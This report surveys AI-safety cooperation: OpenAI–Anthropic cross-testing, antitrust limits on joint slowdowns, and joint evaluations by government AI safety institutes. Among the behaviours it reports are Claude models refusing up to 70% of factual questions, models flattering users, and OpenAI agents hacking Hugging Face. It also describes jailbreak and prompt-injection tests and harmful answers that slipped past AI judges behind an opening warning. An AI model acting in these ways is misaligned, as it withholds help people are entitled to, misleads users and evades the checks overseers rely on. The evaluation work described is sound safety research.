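Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum publishes guidance on testing and safeguards and helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for outside safety research. In March 2025 its members agreed to tell each other about flaws in their models, attacks on those models, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. These are easier for competitors to discuss because a company can usually describe them without revealing its upcoming releases or prices. Outsiders still know too little about individual warnings to judge how well the arrangement works.

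In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on models the other had already released. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both used an API, and each relaxed some of the filters around its models so that the other could see how the models themselves behaved.

In one test, OpenAI asked factual questions without letting the models look anything up. The Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, which kept their errors down but made them less useful. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and were wrong more often. These two models also resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards) better than the Claude models. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 much too willing to help simulated users with drug synthesis, biological weapons and terrorist attacks. It judged o3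 to be at least as well behaved overall as its own models. All the models except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them too readily.

OpenAI and Anthropic each published results in which the other did better, which is unusual in any industry. But the tests were limited to released models, and OpenAI had already launched GPT-5 by the time the findings came out that August. Around the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying OpenAI had broken terms of service that forbid customers to use Claude to build competing products. An OpenAI co-founder said the cutoff had nothing to do with the tests.

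In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic came close to a legally binding agreement to stress-test each other's AI. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* places this before that year's security incidents, so the companies were not simply reacting to them. A contract could have settled matters that the 2025 exercise left to goodwill, such as access to unreleased models and the right to publish. It is unclear why the companies did not complete the agreement. Fear of distillation is at least as plausible an explanation as antitrust law, because a tester with deep access collects the same outputs that a copier would want. Antitrust law had not prevented the earlier tests, and testing a rival's model does not limit what the rival sells.

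### Which agreements the law forbids

Antitrust law is based on the idea that customers do best when companies compete. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 therefore bans contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own does not break it, even if rivals then do the same for their own reasons.

Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts usually apply the **rule of reason**, which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, hardly ever help customers, so courts treat them as illegal **per se**, or in themselves, and companies cannot defend them by pointing to good motives or results. Agreements to limit output are in this group because a smaller supply usually means higher prices. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree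 to Pause?*, warns that a court could see a joint pause as a limit on output, since competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

Safety may not be a good defence even under the rule of reason. An American engineers' association banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition was good, and the engineers could not ask a court to decide otherwise for their profession. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had bought nothing from them.

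Anyone who wins damages under US antitrust law receives three times the loss, plus legal costs. Suppose ten million subscribers pay for AI models, and a jury finds that an illegal slowdown made each subscription worth $1 a month less for a year. The loss would be $120 million, and the companies would owe $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one company. Even if federal officials decided not to sue, customers and state attorneys general still could.

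The risk varies widely between the kinds of cooperation that AI companies have discussed.

| Conduct | Probable treatment | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a rival about a vulnerability | Rule of reason; low risk | Adding prices, customers or release plans |
| Agreeing on a test standard | Rule of reason; moderate risk | Writing the standard so that smaller rivals fail it |
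| Agreeing to slow development | Possibly illegal per se | Making the promise binding and punishing those who break it |

When a company warns a rival about a vulnerability, both remain free to sell what they like. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Warning a rival about a way to make AI models give weapons advice is similar.

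Test standards can help customers compare products, but companies can also use them to shut out competitors. In the 1980s American makers of steel electrical conduit recruited new members for a fire-safety association and sent them to its annual meeting, where they voted to keep plastic conduit out of the national electrical code. The steel makers said plastic was a fire hazard. A jury found that they had restrained trade, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that they were not immune from liability. A group of AI companies would face less legal risk if it let smaller developers and outside experts help write its standard, and let each company decide how to respond to a bad score.

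The legal risk of slowing development depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Felstead examines a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous abilities, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. The scheme raises little legal concern if each company decides for itself whether to pause, but a signed agreement between the companies might be illegal per se. Separate contracts between each company and the same auditor are easier to defend, although one company's failed test would still delay another company's product.

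An effective pause would need firm promises, notices, inspections and penalties, so that no company had to worry about being the only one to stop. In court, those same features would prove that the companies had made an agreement and show its exact terms.

### From an essay to a lawsuit

Support for slowing down grew after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Later that month, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case it became necessary. Signatories included Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Semafor reported that Anthropic and OpenAI backed the statement, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed and argued against restricting superintelligence to a few institutions.

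On the weekend of 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI was now speeding up its own development, and that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face hack might be able to take over the whole internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, but did not ask them to stop training models. He thought slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two before models became critically powerful.

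The first step in Amodei's essay was to let embedded evaluators into each company. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and the third was to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging". He said government mediation would help, and that companies would need a narrow antitrust waiver for certain conversations about safety.

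Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI includes xAI, both responded favourably. Two days after the essay appeared, Altman said OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* say the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked documents or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer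 and the replies as acceptance. They also argue that his request for a waiver shows the companies knew they were coordinating, and that Altman's refusal to wait for one shows intent.

The plaintiffs do not say that the companies invented their fears about safety, and they have little need to, because good motives would not save an agreement that was illegal per se. But they must prove that an agreement existed. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that plaintiffs must allege more than similar behaviour by competitors before a case like this can go ahead. Companies may also lawfully jointly ask the government for a new law, even one that would reduce competition. The defendants can therefore say that Amodei was arguing for a policy and that others agreed with him. Lehane's remark is more awkward for them, because it confirms that competitors worked together privately, though not what they worked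 on.

The plaintiffs must also show that they lost something. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace made this look difficult. But on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its newest model by at least six weeks. This gives the plaintiffs a definite delay to cite, though it does not prove an agreement, because Anthropic made the decision alone. News coverage up to early December mentions no ruling in the case.

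### The government's answer

AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for an exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration has dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to protect themselves from competition. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they wanted as broad, whereas Amodei had asked in his essay for a narrow one. The scope matters because permission to discuss safety thresholds would harm competition much less than permission to agree on release dates.

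The administration also opposes slowing down for reasons unrelated to competition law. Days before Amodei's essay appeared, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted the Treasury's view: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the White House accord of 29 September as asking companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves. Companies don't need a waiver to police themselves, but they would need one to safely make binding promises to police one another.

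The administration is open to some antitrust exemptions. In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence Legislative Recommendations* suggested that Congress consider letting copyright holders bargain jointly with AI companies without antitrust liability. That would help copyright holders get better prices from AI companies, but the companies want an exemption for themselves.

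### What companies can do without a waiver

Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests. American law offers several kinds of protection.

| Route | What it offers | What it does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Registered research venture | Rule of reason, and single instead of triple damages | Limits on members' research outside the venture |
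| Standards organisation | The same protection for the organisation | The companies that take part |
| Agency letter | A statement of whether officials expect to sue | Lawsuits by customers or states |
| Defense Production Act agreement | A defence against antitrust claims | Anything the government does not sponsor |
| Law that requires a pause | Companies obey the law, not each other | Anything beyond what the law requires |

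The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, gives research ventures some protection from antitrust lawsuits. Companies that want to study deception in models together would write an agreement and notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing it. They could then pool staff, data and results with much less legal risk. But the act excludes agreements that restrict what members research elsewhere, except where this is needed to protect the venture's secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic could therefore use it to build a better test together, but it would not protect an agreement between them to slow down.

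To learn the agencies' view before they act, companies could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it expects to challenge the plan, or they could ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Neither answer would bind a judge in a case like *Buist*. Slow replies are another problem, although in 2020 the agencies promised to answer within seven days about joint projects against Covid-19.

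The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors for national defence. The attorney general must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement would not work, and companies that keep to the terms have a defence if sued. Such an agreement could in principle set a joint limit on dangerous models, but only if the administration wanted one. The White House accord does not give companies the same protection just because the president published it. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had knowingly gone along with it.

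Felstead points out that a law requiring companies to stop at a certain threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, but he considers it the least likely solution in the near term. Agencies could act sooner. The Justice Department and the FTC have opened an inquiry into how competitors may work together, and several people have used it to ask for clearer rules on AI safety. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a collection of expert views from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found little support for an exemption passed by Congress. The most common view was that existing law was adequate but guidance from the agencies would help. One expert worried that an exemption would soon be out of date, and another that companies would abuse it.

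Companies that sell in Europe also have to follow EU law, which bans agreements that restrict competition and allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. An American waiver would not change this. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers had agreed to hold back a technology, not to fix prices. An AI slowdown would involve something close to this, although the carmakers' agreement made the public less safe. EU law does allow an agreement that promotes technical progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. A shared safety test could meet those conditions much more easily than a joint delay.

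### Would an exemption protect the public or the companies?

Critics point out that the companies asking for permission to slow down are those that would gain most from keeping their present positions. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but observes that Anthropic is winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If four companies each plan to spend $10 billion on a new model, mainly because the others are doing so, an agreement to wait a year lets each put off that spending while its customers keep paying for the old model. The companies benefit whether or not the delay makes anyone safer, so their support for a delay is not evidence that it would improve safety.

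Agreed safety standards could also keep new companies out. A set of tests that costs $50 million is trivial for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but would take half the revenue of a company with $100 million. Rivals who are allowed to discuss when a model is ready may also learn enough about each other's plans to stop competing on price. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

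This fear has a precedent in the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of using a joint research programme on air pollution to delay cleaner cars. They had agreed to share their patents on pollution-control equipment and, according to the government, not to compete in developing or installing it. The companies settled without admitting guilt. To an outsider, the programme would have looked like cooperation in the public interest.

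People who want an antitrust exemption can still argue that companies need one. A company that slows down alone mostly hands its lead to a less careful rival. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and no company did. Felstead attributes this to each company's doubt that the others would follow. If each company would prefer to slow down as long as the others did (a stag hunt), binding promises and inspections could supply the missing trust, but antitrust law makes those promises legally risky to sign. If each would do better by racing ahead whatever the others did (a prisoner's dilemma), the promises would also need penalties, which are even harder to defend in court.

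Amodei discussed the legal problem openly, and within a week the plaintiffs in *Buist* cited the discussion as evidence against Anthropic. Lawyers at other companies may conclude it is safer to say nothing about joint safety plans. That would make honest cooperation rarer without making secret collusion easier to find.

So far, though, the law has not stopped the companies from talking. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind worked together for weeks without a waiver, and a lawsuit followed only after they had publicly discussed slowing down. The evidence that antitrust law blocks safety work is therefore much stronger for binding limits on development than for warnings and tests. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) also lists other obstacles that an exemption could not remove, including competition with China, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition. Clear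 guidance on warnings and tests, combined with a law on any limits to development, would give companies most of what they need without letting them set the limits themselves.

### Agreeing on how fast AI is improving

By December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, according to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026). They still disagreed about how to measure the improvement and when it should lead them to slow down.

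Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed on 22 November that the industry use perplexity as a common measure of ability. A language model predicts text piece by piece, giving a probability to each possible next piece. Perplexity shows how surprised it is by what actually comes next:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each correct piece. A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. If a new version raises the probability to 1/8, perplexity falls to 8. Developers can calculate perplexity while a model is still training. But to compare their models this way, companies would have to use the same text, keep it out of their training data, and allow for the different ways their models divide text into pieces. A model can also learn to use tools or plan an attack without becoming much better at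 predicting text.

METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace is closer to what worries Amodei, but it relies on interviews and internal records that rivals cannot easily compare. The two kinds of measure could also give different results, because a company might do research at twice its previous speed for months before its next model shows a large improvement in perplexity.

On 30 November the companies published separate proposals for the whole industry within hours of each other. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes stopping AI development altogether as "both infeasible and undesirable", but calls for a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Amodei uses this term for AI that develops its own successors, generation after generation, without people taking part or understanding the process. He would start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days,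 which a regulator could extend. During that period, a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve future frontier models.

InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026) explains that Anthropic is trying a pause on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei thinks this is long enough to break the tightest feedback loop, in which a new model immediately starts work on its successor. OpenAI proposed two safety principles for the industry the same day. The two companies thus agree that the industry needs common rules, but neither has to follow the other's.

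If companies share data on their progress, one that learns a rival is about to overtake it may hurry, as close competitors do in some of the race models. Recent figures on unreleased products are also among the information that antitrust lawyers least like competitors to exchange. An independent body could reduce both risks by collecting the figures privately and announcing only whether a company had crossed a threshold, though OpenAI and Anthropic would first have to agree on the threshold.

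## What joint tests and joint reports have achieved

Government institutes had already been testing models together since 2024 when Anthropic and OpenAI were still debating how to measure AI progress. The institutes' results, along with two documents by international groups of scientists, show which kinds of joint work can be finished despite the obstacles.

### The first test: one model, different scores

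In October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave Llama 3.1 405B the same public tests, so their scores should have been almost identical. But on a test of school mathematics, Singapore's first score was 89.9%, while Britain's was 94.8% and the United States' was 96.4%, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*.

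The teams exchanged their code and records of the model's answers, and found two causes. Their programs picked out the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on how much the model could write. After corrections, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, although the model had not changed.

A reading test produced a larger gap because the teams chose different ways to instruct the model. The American team told it to reason step by step, spent time refining detailed instructions, and got a score of 82.7 out of 100. The other two gave basic instructions. Singapore, which included four worked examples, got 77.5, and Britain, which included none, got 73.3. Each method is defensible, because the American one comes closer to the model's best performance and the British one to what a casual user would see. But if a law set the pass mark at 80, the model would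 pass under the American method and fail under the other two.

The American institute also tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the examples of reasoning were all in English, so the test may have caused part of the gap.

### Safeguards in ten languages

Singapore led a second exercise in early 2025 to test whether safeguards work as well in other languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea as participants. The United States, which had helped lead the first exercise, is not listed.

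The institutes tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with up to 699 prompts per language about privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were generally a little worse in other languages than in English, and defences against jailbreaks were the weakest. In Japan's own tests, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English. The institutes did not reveal which model had which score, which spared the developers embarrassment but meant users could not use the results to choose the safer model.

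The institutes also tested whether an AI model could mark the answers, because human review is slow and expensive. The model disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, the highest rate for any language. In a more detailed Japanese count, reviewers found 111 of 800 answers unacceptable, and the AI judge caught only 52 of them, fewer than half. It often missed answers that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

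National differences affected even these technical tests. Canadian reviewers found that some questions about breaking copyright made no sense under Canadian law, which, for example, no longer protects T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The French and English reviewers also disagreed about two similar answers on disabling copyright protection, because only the French reviewer thought the details were specific enough to act on.

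### AI agents

The same nine participants published a third exercise in July 2025, on AI agents that use tools such as email and file search. The United States is again not listed as a participant, although the nine ran some of the hacking tests with software from the US institute.

For the part on fraud and data leaks, the institutes gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful. Others were harmless but involved a file or web page containing a malicious instruction, or were easy to mishandle, such as sending private information when two contacts had the same name. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one agent and 23% for the other.

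These rates reflect both unsafe behaviour and incompetence, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not complete it. The agents sometimes resisted malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following them in Farsi. The Canadian team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

The samples were also small, with 156 tasks in each language. One agent passed 57.1% of tasks in English and 47.4% in Farsi. If the two sets of results are independent, the margin of error on that 9.7-point gap is about 11 percentage points, so the gap could be due to chance.

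Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests on two open-weight models, changing one setting at a time. The choice of test set affected success more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text a model could use brought almost no extra successes, and neither removing a tool nor changing the instructions had a significant effect. More randomness in the answers made one model perform worse, but the detailed analysis and the summary differ on which model it was.

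Some failures were due more to the tests than to the models. On one set of challenges, the institutes found signs of technical faults, such as missing files, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. One task misnamed a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A government that looked only at the scores could have underestimated what the models could do.

The Network does not appear to have run a fourth exercise, but Singapore's AISI ran a smaller one with a partner. It used more realistic tasks to study how agents leak data during routine work, as *Testing AI Agents for Data Leakage Risks in Realistic Tasks* explains.

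### What the Network's members agreed

After the third exercise, the Network began to document good practice. In February 2026 it published eight areas of agreement and five open questions. In July it completed its first best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), under its new initials, NAAIMES.

The document repeats February's advice on stating a test's purpose and methods. It also includes two lessons from the joint exercises, that evaluators should check AI judges against human ones and look for faults in the test. Members recommend dividing the questions into three separate groups: a handful for first experiments, 70–80% of the total for improving the prompts, and 20–30% for the final score.

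Choosing a prompt on one set of questions and scoring it on another prevents the common error of mistaking luck for ability. Suppose a model's true success rate is 50% whatever the prompt, and an evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 100 questions. If the results are independent, chance alone will lift the best score to about 59%. An evaluator who reports that score will think the best prompt has revealed a hidden ability. On new questions, the same prompt would score about 50%.

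In the guidance, members agreed on how to properly run existing automated tests, mostly tests of ability. The guidance doesn't cover how to build a test or interpret the result, so members have not agreed on what result should worry a government. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and agents, which were the subjects of the Network's last two exercises, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous.

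Three institutes separately addressed some of the questions left open in February, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute recommended publishing a test's purpose and methods but withholding details that could help with weapons, hacking or jailbreaks. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to first identify the decision their test should inform. Singapore's discussed how to test a whole product instead of the model alone. Other members have not adopted these views.

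It is unclear how much members use the guidance. They wrote it for outside evaluators and do not have to follow it themselves. Much of it builds on NIST's guidelines, so some American practice probably matches it already. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the February agreement reflected much of CAISI's own work. So the United States has influenced the common methods without joining the last two tests. NIST also says that CAISI takes part to "counter authoritarian influence", which gives China a reason to distrust the methods even if they are sound.

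Repeating the first exercise would be a simple way to check the guidance. If three institutes followed the guidance with the same model and questions, and their reading scores still differed by nine points, it would need more detail. The guidance could matter most in the EU, where the code of practice already calls for companies to provide tests that others can reproduce.

### Two documents by scientists

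Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared scientific assessment of advanced AI. The first *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain commissioned the report, and its AI Security Institute provides much of the secretariat.

More than 30 people write the report under Yoshua Bengio. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a fuller draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, civil society groups and a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The writers consider all comments but have the final say, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), so no government can block a finding. Governments also don't have to accept the findings, because the report does not claim to represent the views of those that support it.

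The second edition concentrates on risks from the most capable models and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition covered. Bengio and colleagues explain that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is high, and that the UN's scientific panel can cover the wider subjects. The change also removed some of the subjects governments disagree on most.

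The United States supported the first edition of the report but not the second. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts of the second but declined to back the final version. They gave no public reason. The report was still published, since its text did not need every government's approval.

There is little evidence that the report has changed policy. In a foreword to the second edition, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, highlighted thresholds for dangerous abilities and "if-then" commitments, in which a developer promises certain steps if a model crosses a threshold. Later that month India hosted the New Delhi summit, whose declaration contained no concrete commitments. Bengio's view, in the headline of Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), was that "the ball is in policymakers' hands".

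The report has had a clearer effect on other scientific work. It was a main source for *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which grew out of a conference of more than 100 people from 11 countries on 26 April 2025. The organisers combined the report with existing research plans, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, NIST and Britain's institute, then revised the draft over several rounds to reflect where participants broadly agreed. This is a good way to find common ground, but it tends to leave out the disagreements that governments most need to understand.

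Contributors to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the second edition, include staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office, India's technology ministry and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. They could contribute without committing their governments to it. The Consensus has no budget, so its influence depends on whether others pay for the research it recommends. That influence is hard to trace because many of its priorities came from existing company and government plans.

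### What the completed work has in common

The table compares these projects with three more sensitive ones described earlier.

| Joint work | Sensitivity of the material | Parties | Access needed | Legal force | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Network test, 2024 | Low | 3 institutes | Published model | None | Causes of differing scores |
| Second Network test, 2025 | Low to moderate | 9 participants | Published models | None | Weak points in safeguards and AI judges |
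| Third Network test, 2025 | Moderate | 9 participants | Mostly published models | None | Unsafe agents and faulty tests |
| Best-practice document, 2026 | Low | 10 members | None | None | Advice on one kind of test |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2026 | Low | Nominees of over 30 countries and organisations | None | None | Shared summary of evidence |
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Low | Over 100 people from 11 countries | None | None | Research agenda |
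| OpenAI and Anthropic's tests, 2025 | Moderate | 2 companies | Released models with some filters relaxed | None | Published faults in each other's models |
| Test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 | High | 2 institutes, 1 company | Unreleased model | None | Findings for Anthropic, partly published |
| Nuclear filter, 2025 | Very high | 1 agency, 1 company | Model, and a list of warning signs | None | Working filter that outsiders cannot fully check |

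The larger groups worked with less sensitive material. More than 30 countries and organisations helped with a summary of published research, but only one agency and one company built the nuclear filter. None of the projects that used secret material had more than three parties. No project in the table created a legal duty.

The Network's tests were easier to arrange because they used published models and covered narrow technical questions. A neutral host also sometimes helps. Singapore has brought together researchers from American and Chinese companies who would find it harder to meet in either country. But China nominated an expert for a report that Britain commissioned, so a neutral host is not essential. Letting scientists control the text and letting governments take part without promising to act on it may matter more.

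A project with these features can be technically easy and still fail to attract a government that objects to the group or sees little benefit in joining. China is outside the Network, even though the Network's first test used a public model and harmless questions. The United States dropped out of the joint tests after the first one, although the second also used public models.

### Does easy work lead to harder work?

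A critic could say that joint work succeeds only when little is at stake. Neither the Network's tests nor the two scientific documents required anyone to delay a model, reveal a secret or change a law. The institutes did not name the models that had performed badly. By this argument, governments can cite such projects as evidence of cooperation while avoiding the decisions that would make AI safer.

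The Claude test and the nuclear filter show that small groups do cooperate on sensitive matters when their members already trust each other. The criticism fits the larger groups well, but it doesn't apply to all joint work.

Defenders of the easier projects reply that these projects build methods and contacts for harder ones. There is some evidence for this. In the second exercise, human reviewers could see the AI judge's verdict before giving their own, which may have influenced them. Japan's team suggested hiding it, and in the third exercise the institutes kept the human reviews separate from the AI verdicts. They also used two AI judges instead of one. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) reports that the EU's AI Office ran hacking tests in the third exercise. A year later, the office gained the power to evaluate companies' models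 itself. The American and British institutes later wrote a joint paper on how to analyse test records.

Some of this work is also worth doing for its own sake. The digital policy specialist Ashton-Hart (2025) argues that good testing requires people from many cultures and languages. The second exercise supports this, because reviewers who knew only English could not have noticed when a model gave a warning in Telugu or Swahili and then helped with the crime.

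There is less evidence that easy projects lead to sensitive ones. The American and British institutes tested Claude at about the same time as the Network ran its first exercise, so that test did not grow out of the Network's work. In September 2026, the White House asked companies to withhold models from Britain, despite two years of contact between the institutes. Testers who work together can learn to trust each other's methods, but their governments decide what they may test.

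The Network's own exercises grew harder over eight months, from tests of school mathematics to tests of agents that commit fraud and hack computers. Its guidance then returned to simpler tests. Members next plan to work on good practice for testing agents, which would help with testing models like the one that broke into Hugging Face. To show that their methods also work for sensitive cases, they would have to try them on an unreleased model or a secret set of questions.
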